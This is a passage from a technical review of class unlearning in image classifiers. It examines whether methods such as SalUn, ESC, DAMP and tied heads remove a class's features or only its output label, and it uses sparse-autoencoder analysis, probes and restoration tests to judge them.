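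A network can lose the label either because the class's we weights in the final layer turn away from its features, or because the features move away from those weights. Both changes satisfy an objective that depends only on the network's output, and neither requires the class's features to mix with those of neighbouring classes.

After SalUn in one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the networks labelled 83% of airplanes as automobiles, 96% of automobiles as birds, and so on through the ten classes in the data set's order. Habbati and colleagues attribute these substitutions to the geometry of the features. Because the substitutions follow that order, it is more likely that their program gave each picture the next label instead of a random one. If so, they trained the network to call airplanes automobiles, and it learned to do that without merging the two groups. In the airplane run, the nearest-centre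 test with five pictures still identified 92.0% of airplanes.

The frozen-layer experiment supports a broader hypothesis that training on the output alone leaves a class separable, whichever layers change. However, the experiment tested only random labelling. Gradient ascent also acts on the output, but it damages the features more than random labelling does. Training on an output objective may therefore remove some features as a side effect, even though the objective doesn't require it.

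Gao and colleagues target the mismatch directly by tying each row of the head to its class's centre, so that training can't succeed by moving the two apart.

### Collapse on new pictures and in larger networks

Neural collapse describes a network's features for training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ratio became very small for training pictures, but not for test pictures. The proof that accuracy on the removed class falls to zero also covers only training pictures, while the accuracies in the tables come from test pictures. The experiments suggest that the conclusion also holds for test pictures, though the proof doesn't establish this.

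Incomplete collapse also helps to explain why a probe can find the removed class in a retrained model. Real networks don't map all pictures of a class to a single point, even when the pictures are new examples of classes they know, so the features of an unfamiliar class can differ from those of the known classes. If a network trained on nine classes did map every picture to one of nine points, a picture of a zebra, the removed class, would have the same features as pictures of horses or some other known class, and no probe could separate them.

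In some experiments, Hui and colleagues found that networks with more collapse had last-layer features that were less useful for a different task. Longer retraining could therefore make a missing class harder to find, even while it improves accuracy on the remaining classes.

Networks differ in how far they have collapsed, which limits methods that depend on collapse. When no training data is available, *Representation Unlearning* (2026) uses the rows of the head in place of the class centres, and it treats incomplete collapse in the original network as a bottleneck for that approach.

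Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from small images and from ResNet-18. Gao and colleagues ran the head-only test only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Habbati and colleagues used only those two datasets. When Gao and colleagues probed a vision transformer after random labelling on CIFAR-10, it recognised 98.64% of the removed class. But the retrained transformer, which also started from ImageNet weights, scored 97.71%, so we can learn little from the comparison about what the original training on the removed class left behind.

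Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, worked on a larger scale, removing 100 to 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 and two more recent kinds of network. They conclude that current methods either ruin the features or do little more than modify the head. When they removed 100 random classes from the ResNet-50, the altered networks' accuracies came close to a retrained model's. Measured by CKA, however, every altered network's features were more similar to the original's than to the retrained model's.

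Some of that likeness is expected, because an altered network starts from the original's weights and a retrained model starts from new ones. The result is consistent with the idea that the head changes while the features mostly stay, but Kim and colleagues didn't freeze the head or the late layers to test which had to change.

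## What analysis of individual features shows

A linear probe that recognises zebras after the zebra class has been removed might rely on stripes, horse shape, or the dry grass behind many zebras. Researchers can't tell which from the probe's score alone. They can't tell from its weights either, because each weight belongs to one entry of the feature vector, and a sub-feature may be spread over many. To find out which sub-features a network has kept, they first have to split the vector into patterns that they can examine one at a time.

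### Splitting a vector into patterns

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the vectors from one layer of a frozen network. For a vector v it computes

z = ReLU(W₁v + b₁)

v̂ = W₂z + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and v̂ is the rebuilt vector. There are many more entries in z than in v, but only a few may be active (above zero) for any one vector. Training enforces this either by penalising large entries of z or by keeping the K largest and setting the rest to zero. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each vector with a few patterns from a large stock. Each entry of z is called an SAE feature. Ideally, one is active for stripes and another for wheels.

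This training normally uses no class labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards which SAE features belong to which class. One method treats each SAE feature as a crude detector for the class. Its precision is the share of pictures activating it that belong to the class, and its recall is the share of the class's pictures that activate it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

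Suppose there are 100 pictures each of zebras, horses, tigers and house cats. A stripe feature is active for 95 zebras and 90 tigers, so its precision for zebras is 95/185, or 51%, its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 0.67. A striped-mane feature is active for 80 zebras and two horses, so its precision is 98%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 0.88. The mane feature ranks higher by F1 because the stripe feature is also active for tigers.

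SAE features only approximate the patterns a network uses. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that SAEs trained with different random seeds produce substantially different sets of features. An SAE can also split a single concept across several features or mix it with other concepts.

### Features for one class, for several, and for whole groups

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a convolutional network that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last stage, chose eight of those features, and looked at the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. The table covers six of the eight.

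| What the SAE feature mostly responds to | Most common aircraft | Share of the 50 patches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 100 |
| Wing and areas near the engines | Boeing 747 | 100 |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | DH-82 | 98 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 90 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 | 78 |
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | A330 | 36 |

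The fairings and the airliner windows are shared sub-features of the kind the recombination argument depends on. The landing gear is more surprising, because all 50 patches came from Boeing 737s even though every airliner has landing gear. Late layers may therefore have class-specific features for parts that many classes share. Looking only at the 50 strongest patches can exaggerate this, though, since other aircraft might activate the same feature more weakly.

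Sharma also set each of the eight features to zero across the whole picture, which never changed the predicted aircraft. Blurring the area around the strongest patch changed the prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. These regions matter to the prediction, but the network's evidence for a class is spread over several SAE features, so removing one leaves enough evidence for the same prediction.

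Some features correspond to groups larger than a class. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels. ImageNet's classes form a tree, in which corgis are dogs and dogs are animals. For each SAE feature, Olson and colleagues found the smallest group in the tree that contains every class activating it, and calculated

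coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of classes in that group)

At layer 24, most features were active either for a single class or for many dissimilar ones. One exception was active for seven kinds of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. At layer 36, 90 features that were active for several classes had a coverage of exactly 1. They matched groups such as whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. These are a small fraction of the 12,288 features in each autoencoder, and full coverage is easier to reach for a small group, such as ImageNet's whales, which include only the grey whale and the orca. Still, a network with a whale feature could lose the orca class and keep the feature for detecting the grey whale.

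Stępień and colleagues train an SAE to learn from class labels, alongside its other training, how many classes each feature serves. A specialist serves about one class and a generalist serves many. On a photograph of a Siamese cat beside a terrier, a feature assigned to one class picked out the cat more sharply than a feature assigned to eight. The method can sort features into specialists and generalists, but it doesn't show how much sharing there would be in an ordinary autoencoder, because the labels shape the features and the researchers set the average number of classes per feature at 40.

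The same study weakened SAE features in proportion to their association with one class. A classifier trained on the rebuilt vectors could then no longer recognize that class, but its accuracy on the others fell by only 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the version of the autoencoder. The classifier wasn't retrained after the edit, so the result shows that an existing classifier relies mostly on the class-specific features. A new probe might still find the class from the shared features.

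### Putting a removed class's features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to test class removal with SAE features. They distinguish deletion, in which a class's specific features disappear from every layer, from suppression, in which the features remain in the middle layers but no longer affect the output. They took ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on the large ImageNet-21K collection, and trained it further on two ten-class data sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They then applied 12 removal methods to the bird class from CIFAR-10 and the petrol pump class from ImageNette.

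For each class, they discarded SAE features that were always or never active and kept those with the highest F1 scores, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNette. They first tested these features on the original network. Deleting the bird features lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and deleting the petrol-pump features lowered accuracy on petrol pumps by 83 to 99 points. Accuracy on the other classes rose by about half a point at most. Unlike Sharma's single features, each set as a whole is necessary for recognizing its own class, but not the others.

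The restoration test has four steps:

1. Run a picture of the removed class through the original and the altered network as far as a chosen layer.
2. Encode both vectors with the autoencoder, which gives a value h_orig for each selected feature in the original network and h_unl in the altered one.
3. Replace the altered network's value with h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl), where α = 10.
4. Decode the result, feed it through the remaining layers of the altered network, and see whether the removed label returns.

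The table shows percentage accuracy on the removed class before the test and after restoring that class's features at layer 8, 9 or 10 of the network's 12.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | ImageNette, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0.00 | 95.70 | 99.60 | 99.40 | 0.00 | 43.44 | 84.83 | 98.97 |
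| Random labels | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 4.30 | 82.82 | 99.76 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 63.30 | 72.80 | 96.30 | 0.00 | 33.17 | 97.14 | 100.00 |
| SCRUB | 6.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 95.87 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 38.50 | 86.70 | 86.70 | 0.00 | 20.76 | 51.55 | 82.34 |
| CF-K | 12.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 27.20 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Jang and colleagues read a high score as suppression and conclude that most methods only suppress a class. They treat EU-K, which resets layers to random weights and retrains them, as effective deletion. Its accuracy on the removed class stayed at zero on both data sets, whichever layer they restored. They attribute the lower scores at layer 8 on ImageNette to the network holding information about a class in deeper layers when the pictures are more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that a signal inserted at layer 8 has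 four more layers to pass through, any of which the removal may have changed, while one inserted at layer 10 has only two.

### Computing a feature and reading it

The restoration test has a larger problem that follows from its formula, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The test inserts feature values from the original network. These features are active almost only for birds, so inserting their values effectively marks the picture as a bird before the late layers process it. If the label then returns, the late layers can still use those values to identify a bird. The test doesn't show whether the altered network's earlier layers still compute the features.

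With α = 1, the formula would simply copy the original value. With α = 10 it goes well past it. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in the original network:

| State of the feature in the altered network | h_unl | Value after restoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Gone | 0 | 10 |

The test inserts a stronger signal the more thoroughly a removal method has deleted the feature, and it inserts nothing if the feature is intact.

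The test can give the wrong answer about what the feature extractor still computes. If only the head has changed, every earlier layer still computes the bird features exactly as before, so the formula does not change them, the bird label does not return, and the result is classed as deletion. If the early layers no longer respond to birds at all but the late layers are unchanged, the test inserts ten times the original signal, the label probably returns, and the result is classed as suppression.

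*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) represents each feature i as a direction φᵢ in a layer's vector space. Later layers read the feature with a second vector rᵢ, whose dot product with the layer's vector should give the feature's strength. A network can fail to use a feature because φᵢ has shrunk or now overlaps with other features, which makes the feature harder for any linear reader to recover. It can also fail because rᵢ no longer matches φᵢ, which a new reader can fix. The restoration test supplies the feature and checks whether the later layers can still read it. A probe is a new reader, so it tests whether the feature can still be recovered from the layer.

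EU-K may therefore have scored perfectly because it left the bird features intact. The usual version resets only the last k layers and freezes the earlier ones, but Jang and colleagues don't give k. If layers 8 to 10 were frozen, their features are identical to the original network's, so the formula inserts nothing and a probe on those layers would find birds as easily as before. If the reset reached those layers, the new late layers never trained on birds and may be unable to turn the signal into the label. In either case, the 0% score is not evidence that the earlier layers have lost anything. CF-K, which usually continues training the last k layers and freezes the others, also has low scores, possibly for the same reason.

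A high score also needs careful interpretation. The retrained network never had a picture labelled "bird" during its further training, so the "bird" row in its head can't have learned to recognize birds. Yet the test makes the network classify almost every bird picture as a bird. One possible explanation is that the row has learned to score low on the nine other classes, and a strong signal unlike any of them could push their scores down until "bird" has the highest score. Inserting an equally strong signal for something other than a bird would test this, but Jang and colleagues report no such control.

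The tenfold signal may also hide real changes to the head. If a removal method had only lowered the constant for "bird", a large enough signal would overcome it. So the 100% scores after random labelling show that the label can be recovered with help from the original network, but not how the method suppressed it.

The experiment would fit the question if it amplified the altered network's own values, replacing h_unl with 10 × h_unl. A feature that the earlier layers no longer compute would stay at zero, so the label could return only if some of the signal had survived. A simpler option would be to report h_unl, which the test already calculates, and compare it with h_orig. Some doubt about the SAE features would remain. Jang and colleagues caution that these features depend on the autoencoder's settings, may not capture everything the network does, and can appear even in untrained networks.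 They also tested only vision transformers.

Masip and colleagues did test a new classification head, although they were studying continual learning and not removal. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time and tracked its features with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one set of features for several networks at once. After the network had learned later classes, they built a new head for each earlier pair from the current directions of that pair's most important features. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but improved only slightly for the others. They attribute most of the loss to features becoming weaker, which they call fading. The demonstration is small, as they say, but it shows that analyzing individual features can detect real loss as well as suppression.

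### When "retrained" starts from a pretrained network

Jang and colleagues retrained the network on the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes, without CIFAR-10's bird pictures. But they started from weights already trained on ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories include many kinds of bird. The retraining row in the restoration table is therefore less alarming than it would be if the network had never seen a bird.

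The problem is worse with ImageNette, which is a subset of ImageNet. The pretraining probably included some of the petrol-pump pictures whose influence the removal was meant to undo, in which case retraining from these weights is not retraining without the data.

When an altered and a retrained network both start from the same pretrained weights, comparing them misses part of what was learned from the class. A probe may score almost the same on both, as in Gao and colleagues' vision transformer, because both inherited the same bird features from pretraining. The small gap is then weak evidence of whether the removal worked.

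A clean reference would need a new pretraining run without any birds, which would take far more computation than the removal methods are designed to save. A reference that starts from the existing pretrained network shows only what CIFAR-10's birds added to a network that could already tell birds from other things. That may be the right comparison for a company that has to withdraw only those pictures, but it is the wrong one if the aim is for the network to lose birds altogether. Testing the pretrained network before any further training would also show how much of the final score was there from the start.

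Jang and colleagues count the retrained network's score as a failure to delete, which makes sense under a standard close to knowledge deletion, but the same score would be the target if the standard were matching a retrained model. Gao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training small ResNets from random weights, and their figures are better evidence of what a network can learn from the remaining classes alone.

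### The shared features are still untested

Jang and colleagues chose features with high F1 scores, which other classes hardly use. Deleting these features did not harm the other classes, which confirms this. But the argument that features outlast the label is about shared features, such as the stripes that zebras share with tigers. In the example with the mane and the stripes, Jang and colleagues would choose the mane first and might never examine the stripes.

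Nor can one assume that a feature is safe because other classes activate it. Masip and colleagues work this out for a simple network with a single output ŷ = w · Σ fᵢφᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in a picture and w is the reader's vector of weights. If y is the correct answer, one training step changes the feature's direction on average by

−η × average of [(ŷ − y) × fᵢ] × w

where η is the step size. This step leaves a feature alone if it is zero in every picture, but it can change one that is active while the network still makes errors, even if that feature is useless for the new task. Suppose the only remaining animals are tigers and striped cats. Stripes are active in every picture but don't help to tell the two apart, so nothing rewards the network for keeping them. In Masip and colleagues' simulations, features in this position deteriorated most.

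After a class is removed, the errors on the remaining classes are already small, so the features they activate should change little. But random labelling creates large errors on the zebra pictures, which activate the stripe feature, so it could alter that feature. The remaining classes may restore it if they depend on it. The simple model can't show which effect is stronger in a real network.

An experiment could test whether removing a class also removes the features it shares with other classes. A researcher would start with a network trained on zebras, horses, tigers and house cats, and sort its SAE features by whether zebras alone or zebras and other animals activate them. The researcher would then compare it with three more networks: one altered to remove zebras, one retrained from random weights without zebras, and one retrained without zebras or tigers. A crosscoder could match the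 features across all four. For each network, the researcher would record how strongly zebra pictures activate the two groups of features, and train one probe for zebras on each group.

If the argument is right, the shared features should remain both in the original network after zebras are removed and in a model retrained without zebras. The stripe feature should be weaker in a model retrained without zebras or tigers. Features used only for zebras should be missing from both retrained models, so finding them in the altered network would be evidence that traces of its original training remain. Repeating the analysis with several autoencoder seeds would show whether the result depends on the particular autoencoder. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

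### A network whose weights can be read

In very small networks, researchers can inspect the weights directly instead of using an autoencoder. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. The input is a list of variables, each true or false. A clause is satisfied if all of its variables are true, and the network should output yes if at least one clause is satisfied. With four clauses of four variables each, a clause represents a class and its variables represent sub-features.

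After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of particular clauses and push the answer towards yes. Others counteract false alarms from variables that don't complete a clause. Kodama and colleagues removed one clause by gradient ascent, by a task vector and by distillation, adjusting each method until the network no longer detected that clause but still detected the others. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

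They compared the weights before and after by cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. They then trained the altered networks further, for up to 60 passes over the data, and recorded when the network again detected 80% of the inputs that satisfy the removed clause. These are the results for formulas whose clauses share no variables:

| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Recovery with the removed clause | Recovery with only the other clauses |
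| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 passes, all runs | 37 passes, 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 passes, all runs | 14 passes, 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 passes, all runs | never |

Gradient ascent made the network miss the clause but left its weights pointing in almost the same directions, so the clause can still be read from them. This is a very clear case of output forgetting without loss of content. The distances for distillation are harder to interpret because hidden neurons have no fixed order. A newly trained student could learn the same clauses and still have each neuron's weights at right angles to those of the neuron in the same position in the original. The recovery times are better evidence that distillation left less behind.

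Surprisingly, training on other clauses often brought the removed one back. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a network that drifted towards answering yes to everything would also seem to recover. But the distilled networks had the same further training and never recovered, so drift alone is an unlikely explanation.

Kodama and colleagues considered two other explanations. Small random changes might undo a shallow removal, or training might restore features that the removed clause shares with the other clauses. To distinguish between these, they measured how much of each weight change lay along the line between the altered weights and the original ones. For the removed clause, the fraction was between 0.97 and 1.00 after task-vector removal. It would average about 0.42 if four weights changed in a random direction, so random drift doesn't fit the result.

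The evidence for shared features is weaker. The fraction was nearly the same whether or not the clauses had variables in common, so shared variables can't be the main cause. Clauses may still share neurons, as the unrelated skills in Michaud and colleagues' networks did. The fraction also ignores sign, so a change directly away from the original weights would score as high as one directly toward them. If a neuron weights a clause's variables about equally, a change that strengthens or weakens all those weights together would lie along the same line without restoring anything specific to that clause.

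The comparison with image classifiers is also limited. In these networks the variables are the input, so no removal method could delete them. The experiment tests whether the network keeps the combination of variables that defines a class. An image network, by contrast, has to compute features such as stripes, and could in principle stop doing so.

### Whether a neuron has one main job

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be worth studying individually. Olah and colleagues found the best-known example, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

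Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that example, now thinks they misread it, and says the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable and that the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent largely because of its design and the weak tools of the time. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

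If so, the neuron is a better example of a shared sub-feature than the zebra's stripes, because it is real rather than hypothetical. A neuron with one main function is not necessarily specific to one class, and a network retrained without cars could learn the same V shape from cats.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, so it bears on image classifiers only indirectly. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one such model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" in response to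 two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. A single prediction can therefore depend on a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

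If most neurons in an image classifier have one main job, researchers could check the autoencoder results by tracking the neurons that respond to stripes from the original network to the altered one. They wouldn't have to worry that an autoencoder trained with a different random seed would have produced different stripe features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) have begun to do something similar in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that most of the removal methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

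## Whether the features can be removed without harming the remaining classes

To hide a removed class from a probe, a method can either delete the class's sub-features or break up the combination of sub-features that identifies the class. Deleting them harms any remaining class that depends on them. Breaking up the combination, as the layer that suppressed stripes only in horse-shaped animals did, may not harm the other classes, but the network still computes the sub-features.

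Four recent methods try to clear a class out of the features as well as the output, and they make this choice differently.

### Tying the head to the class centres

The head-only runs showed that a row of the head can turn away from its class's features without the features changing. Gao and colleagues prevent this by replacing each row with the average feature vector of its class, which they update during training so that the row follows the features. Any of the usual removal methods can be used with this head.

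Removing a class is harder when each class's row in the classifier is the centre of that class's features. Suppose the network has collapsed, so that every picture of the removed class has the same features m, and let mⱼ be the centre of another class. Each picture scores m·m = ‖m‖² on its own row and mⱼ·m, which is at most ‖mⱼ‖ ‖m‖, on the other. If all centres have the same length, the picture keeps its label unless mⱼ equals m. To remove the label, training has to merge the class with another, make its centre shorter than the others, or scatter its pictures. Only merging and scattering hide the class, since a class with a short centre can still form a separate group.

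The table compares ordinary heads with tied ones after the removal of one CIFAR-10 class. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Label accuracy on the removed class, ordinary → tied | Probe on the removed class, ordinary → tied | Accuracy on the remaining classes, ordinary → tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 0.00 → 80.70 | 92.49 → 85.71 | 92.93 → 94.27 |
| SalUn | 0.00 → 78.07 | 92.57 → 84.68 | 93.19 → 94.33 |
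| NegGrad+ | 0.00 → 54.50 | 67.09 → 68.02 | 92.85 → 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 → 33.78 | 74.79 → 60.68 | 91.37 → 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 → 12.91 | 85.29 → 31.16 | 91.84 → 91.79 |

With UNSIR, the probe's accuracy drops from 85% to 31%, far below the retrained model's 77.35%, with almost no extra harm to the remaining classes. The nearest-centre test identifies only 9.29% of the removed class's pictures, so UNSIR seems to have scattered their features.

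With random labels, tying the head mostly makes the removal fail. The network still labels 80.70% of the removed class correctly, and the probe still scores higher than on the retrained model. Gao and colleagues tested five methods in six settings with tied heads, and the probe fell below the retrained model's score in 19 of the 30 combinations, which doesn't support their claim that this happens "consistently". Only UNSIR lowered the probe's score below the retrained model's in all six settings.

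Deleting the removed class's row afterwards would deal with the leftover label without harming the other classes. But tying the head harms the remaining classes more on harder data. After UNSIR removed 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, tying the head reduced the probe's accuracy from 61.10% to 23.02% and accuracy on the remaining classes from 65.46% to 61.34%.

### Deleting the directions a class uses most

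Lee and colleagues leave the trained weights alone and edit the feature vector just before the head. Their method, Erasing Space Concept (ESC), needs only pictures of the removed class:

1. Run these pictures through f and collect their feature vectors in a grid.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find a set of directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the vectors each one accounts for.
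3. Discard the first few directions.
4. From then on, remove those directions from the features of every picture, whatever its class.

ESC doesn't first subtract an overall average from the features, so the leading direction lies close to the removed class's average features. Much of that average is common to all classes. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, the features of any two classes had a cosine similarity above 0.5. ESC therefore deletes some shared features along with those specific to the removed class.

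In the four-animal example, all zebras have the features (1, 1, 0) for stripes, horse shape and cat shape, so ESC finds one direction, an equal mix of stripes and horse shape. The last column gives the score from a new probe with weights 1, 0 and −1.

| Animal | Features before | Features after ESC | New probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zebra | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| horse | (0, 1, 0) | (−½, ½, 0) | −½ |
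| tiger | (1, 0, 1) | (½, −½, 1) | −½ |
| house cat | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | −1 |

The three remaining animals are still distinct, though the horse and the tiger have lost some of their features. The zebra can still be identified because it has no features left. With a threshold of −¼, the new probe accepts every zebra and nothing else.

In real networks, Lee and colleagues' own probes found little trace of the removed classes. After they removed ten CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-18, a probe recognised 0.59% of those classes' test pictures, down from 69.40%. The network's accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 79.70% to 74.21%. When they removed 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes from a large vision transformer, the probe's score fell from 90.50% to 0.20%, with no loss of accuracy on the remaining classes. The transformer may have avoided a loss because it had more spare capacity for its features.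 Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet pictures.

A second version, ESC-T, is meant to do less harm to the remaining classes. It deletes single entries of the directions instead of whole directions, and chooses them by training a mask until the head mislabels the removed pictures. On CIFAR-100 this brought accuracy on the remaining classes back up to 76.73%, but the probe's accuracy on the removed classes was then 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 it was 25.07%, compared with 8.23% for plain ESC. One would expect this from a mask trained on the output, because training can stop as soon as the head is wrong, even if a new head might still recognise the removed classes.

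Cai and colleagues got a much worse result for ESC when they removed a single CIFAR-100 class. ESC scored 52.76 on the harmonic mean of the probe's accuracy on the remaining classes and 100 minus its accuracy on the removed class. If accuracy on the remaining classes was near 78%, as it was for similar methods, the probe must have recognised roughly 60% of the removed class's images. The two studies used different training and removed different numbers of classes, so neither result refutes the other. The zebra at (0, 0, 0) shows how a class can lose its main directions and still be distinguishable from the others.

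### Deleting only what the other classes don't explain

DAMP, from Hatami and colleagues, is designed to spare shared features. It divides the network into five stages and edits the weights of the layer that follows each one. At each stage it does the following:

1. Average the layer's inputs for each class, giving μ for the removed class and one average for each remaining class.
2. Find the mixture of the remaining averages that comes closest to μ, and subtract it. What is left is the residual, the part of μ that the other classes don't explain.
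3. Scale the residual to length 1 and call it q.
4. Replace the next layer's weights W with W(I − α q qᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the edit.

The new weights reduce the layer's response to q by a fraction α and leave its response to directions at right angles to q unchanged. The averages of the remaining classes have no component along q, so the layer responds to the average horse as before. Individual horses vary around that average, and the layer's response to any part of that variation along q falls by the same fraction α.

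The strength depends on a linear probe that separates the removed class from the rest at that stage. If its accuracy is a, then

α = (2a − 1) × (stage number / 5)

with the first factor kept between 0 and 1. A probe accuracy of 90% gives α = 0.32 at the second stage and 0.8 at the fifth. The smaller edits in early stages reflect the usual view that early layers hold general features. The fifth edit changes only the head, so anything DAMP does to f(x) itself comes from the first four, where α is at most 0.8.

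In the zebra example, DAMP does nothing. A zebra's features equal a horse's plus a tiger's minus a house cat's:

(1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1)

Removing only the zebra leaves a residual of zero, because the other animals' features fully account for the zebra's. If tigers are removed too, the residual is (1, 0, 0), which represents stripes, and deleting stripes does not harm the horse or the house cat. DAMP thus finds the sub-features that only the removed classes used. Real layers have hundreds of entries, so even a class whose visible parts are all shared usually leaves some residual.

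To judge the result, Hatami and colleagues define selectivity at each layer:

selectivity = (fall in AUC for detecting the removed class) − (fall in accuracy on the remaining classes)

Selectivity is the drop in AUC minus the drop in accuracy, both measured from the original network using linear classifiers trained on that layer. If AUC drops from 99% to 80% and accuracy from 90% to 88%, selectivity is 19 − 2 = 17 points. A method that only changes the head scores zero. In tests that removed cats and dogs from a small convolutional network, most earlier methods scored near zero or below, and DAMP came closer to the retrained model. But the measure gives a point of AUC and a point of accuracy equal weight. A method that lowered AUC by 49 points and accuracy by 20 would score 29, so selectivity needs to be read alongside the drop in accuracy.

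The fair way to measure that harm is to compare the method with deleting the row, which never lowers accuracy on the remaining classes and often raises it. DAMP reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero in every case below. The figures show accuracy on the remaining classes, in per cent.

| Network, data and classes removed | Original | Row deleted | DAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 89.60 | 90.90 | 90.33 |
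| Small network, CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 89.66 | 93.04 | 90.34 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 84.61 | 89.36 | 83.92 |
| Small network, CIFAR-100, 5 of 100 | 67.57 | 67.96 | 67.42 |
| Small network, Tiny-ImageNet, 10 of 200 | 54.78 | 54.92 | 34.68 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, 10 of 200 | 53.34 | 53.45 | 52.12 |

Next to the original, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost less than a point. Next to row deletion, it lost more than five.

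The small network's large loss on Tiny-ImageNet, 20 points, may come from rounding error. Its head takes only 128 features as input, and the averages of the 190 remaining classes can span all 128 dimensions. When they do, the residual for a removed class would be zero in exact arithmetic, and the method would skip it. On a computer, rounding can leave a tiny vector with an arbitrary direction, which the method would stretch to length 1 and delete. Hatami and colleagues don't discuss this, so it is only a guess, but the ResNet-18 lost little on the same data, and its head takes 512 features, too many for 190 averages to span.

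In some experiments they also raised α by hand, adding 3 at every stage for the vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. The edit multiplies the layer's response to the class-specific direction q by 1 − α, so a value of 1 removes the response. Taken at face value, values between 3 and 4 multiply it by something between −2 and −3, which makes the response stronger than before and reverses its sign. This can suppress a label without removing the network's response to q.

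### Moving a class on top of the others

ESC and DAMP delete directions. Cai and colleagues' ERASE instead replaces the features of the removed class with features that would be normal for some other class. It works on the feature vector z that a company is about to send to a customer:

1. Remove from z every direction that the head ignores. The scores don't change.
2. If the head predicts the removed class, choose one of the remaining classes at random as the target, and use the same target whenever that picture comes back.
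3. Estimate the target's centre θ and how its pictures spread around it.
4. Replace the features with θ + Γ(z − μ), where μ is the removed class's centre and Γ is a matrix that reshapes its spread to match the target's.
5. Push the result along the target's row of the head until the head is almost certain of the target.

With a single feature, Γ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose zebras have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and horses have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Γ is then ½, and a zebra at 7 moves to 1 + ½ × (7 − 5) = 2. This is one standard deviation above the horse average, just as 7 is one standard deviation above the zebra average.

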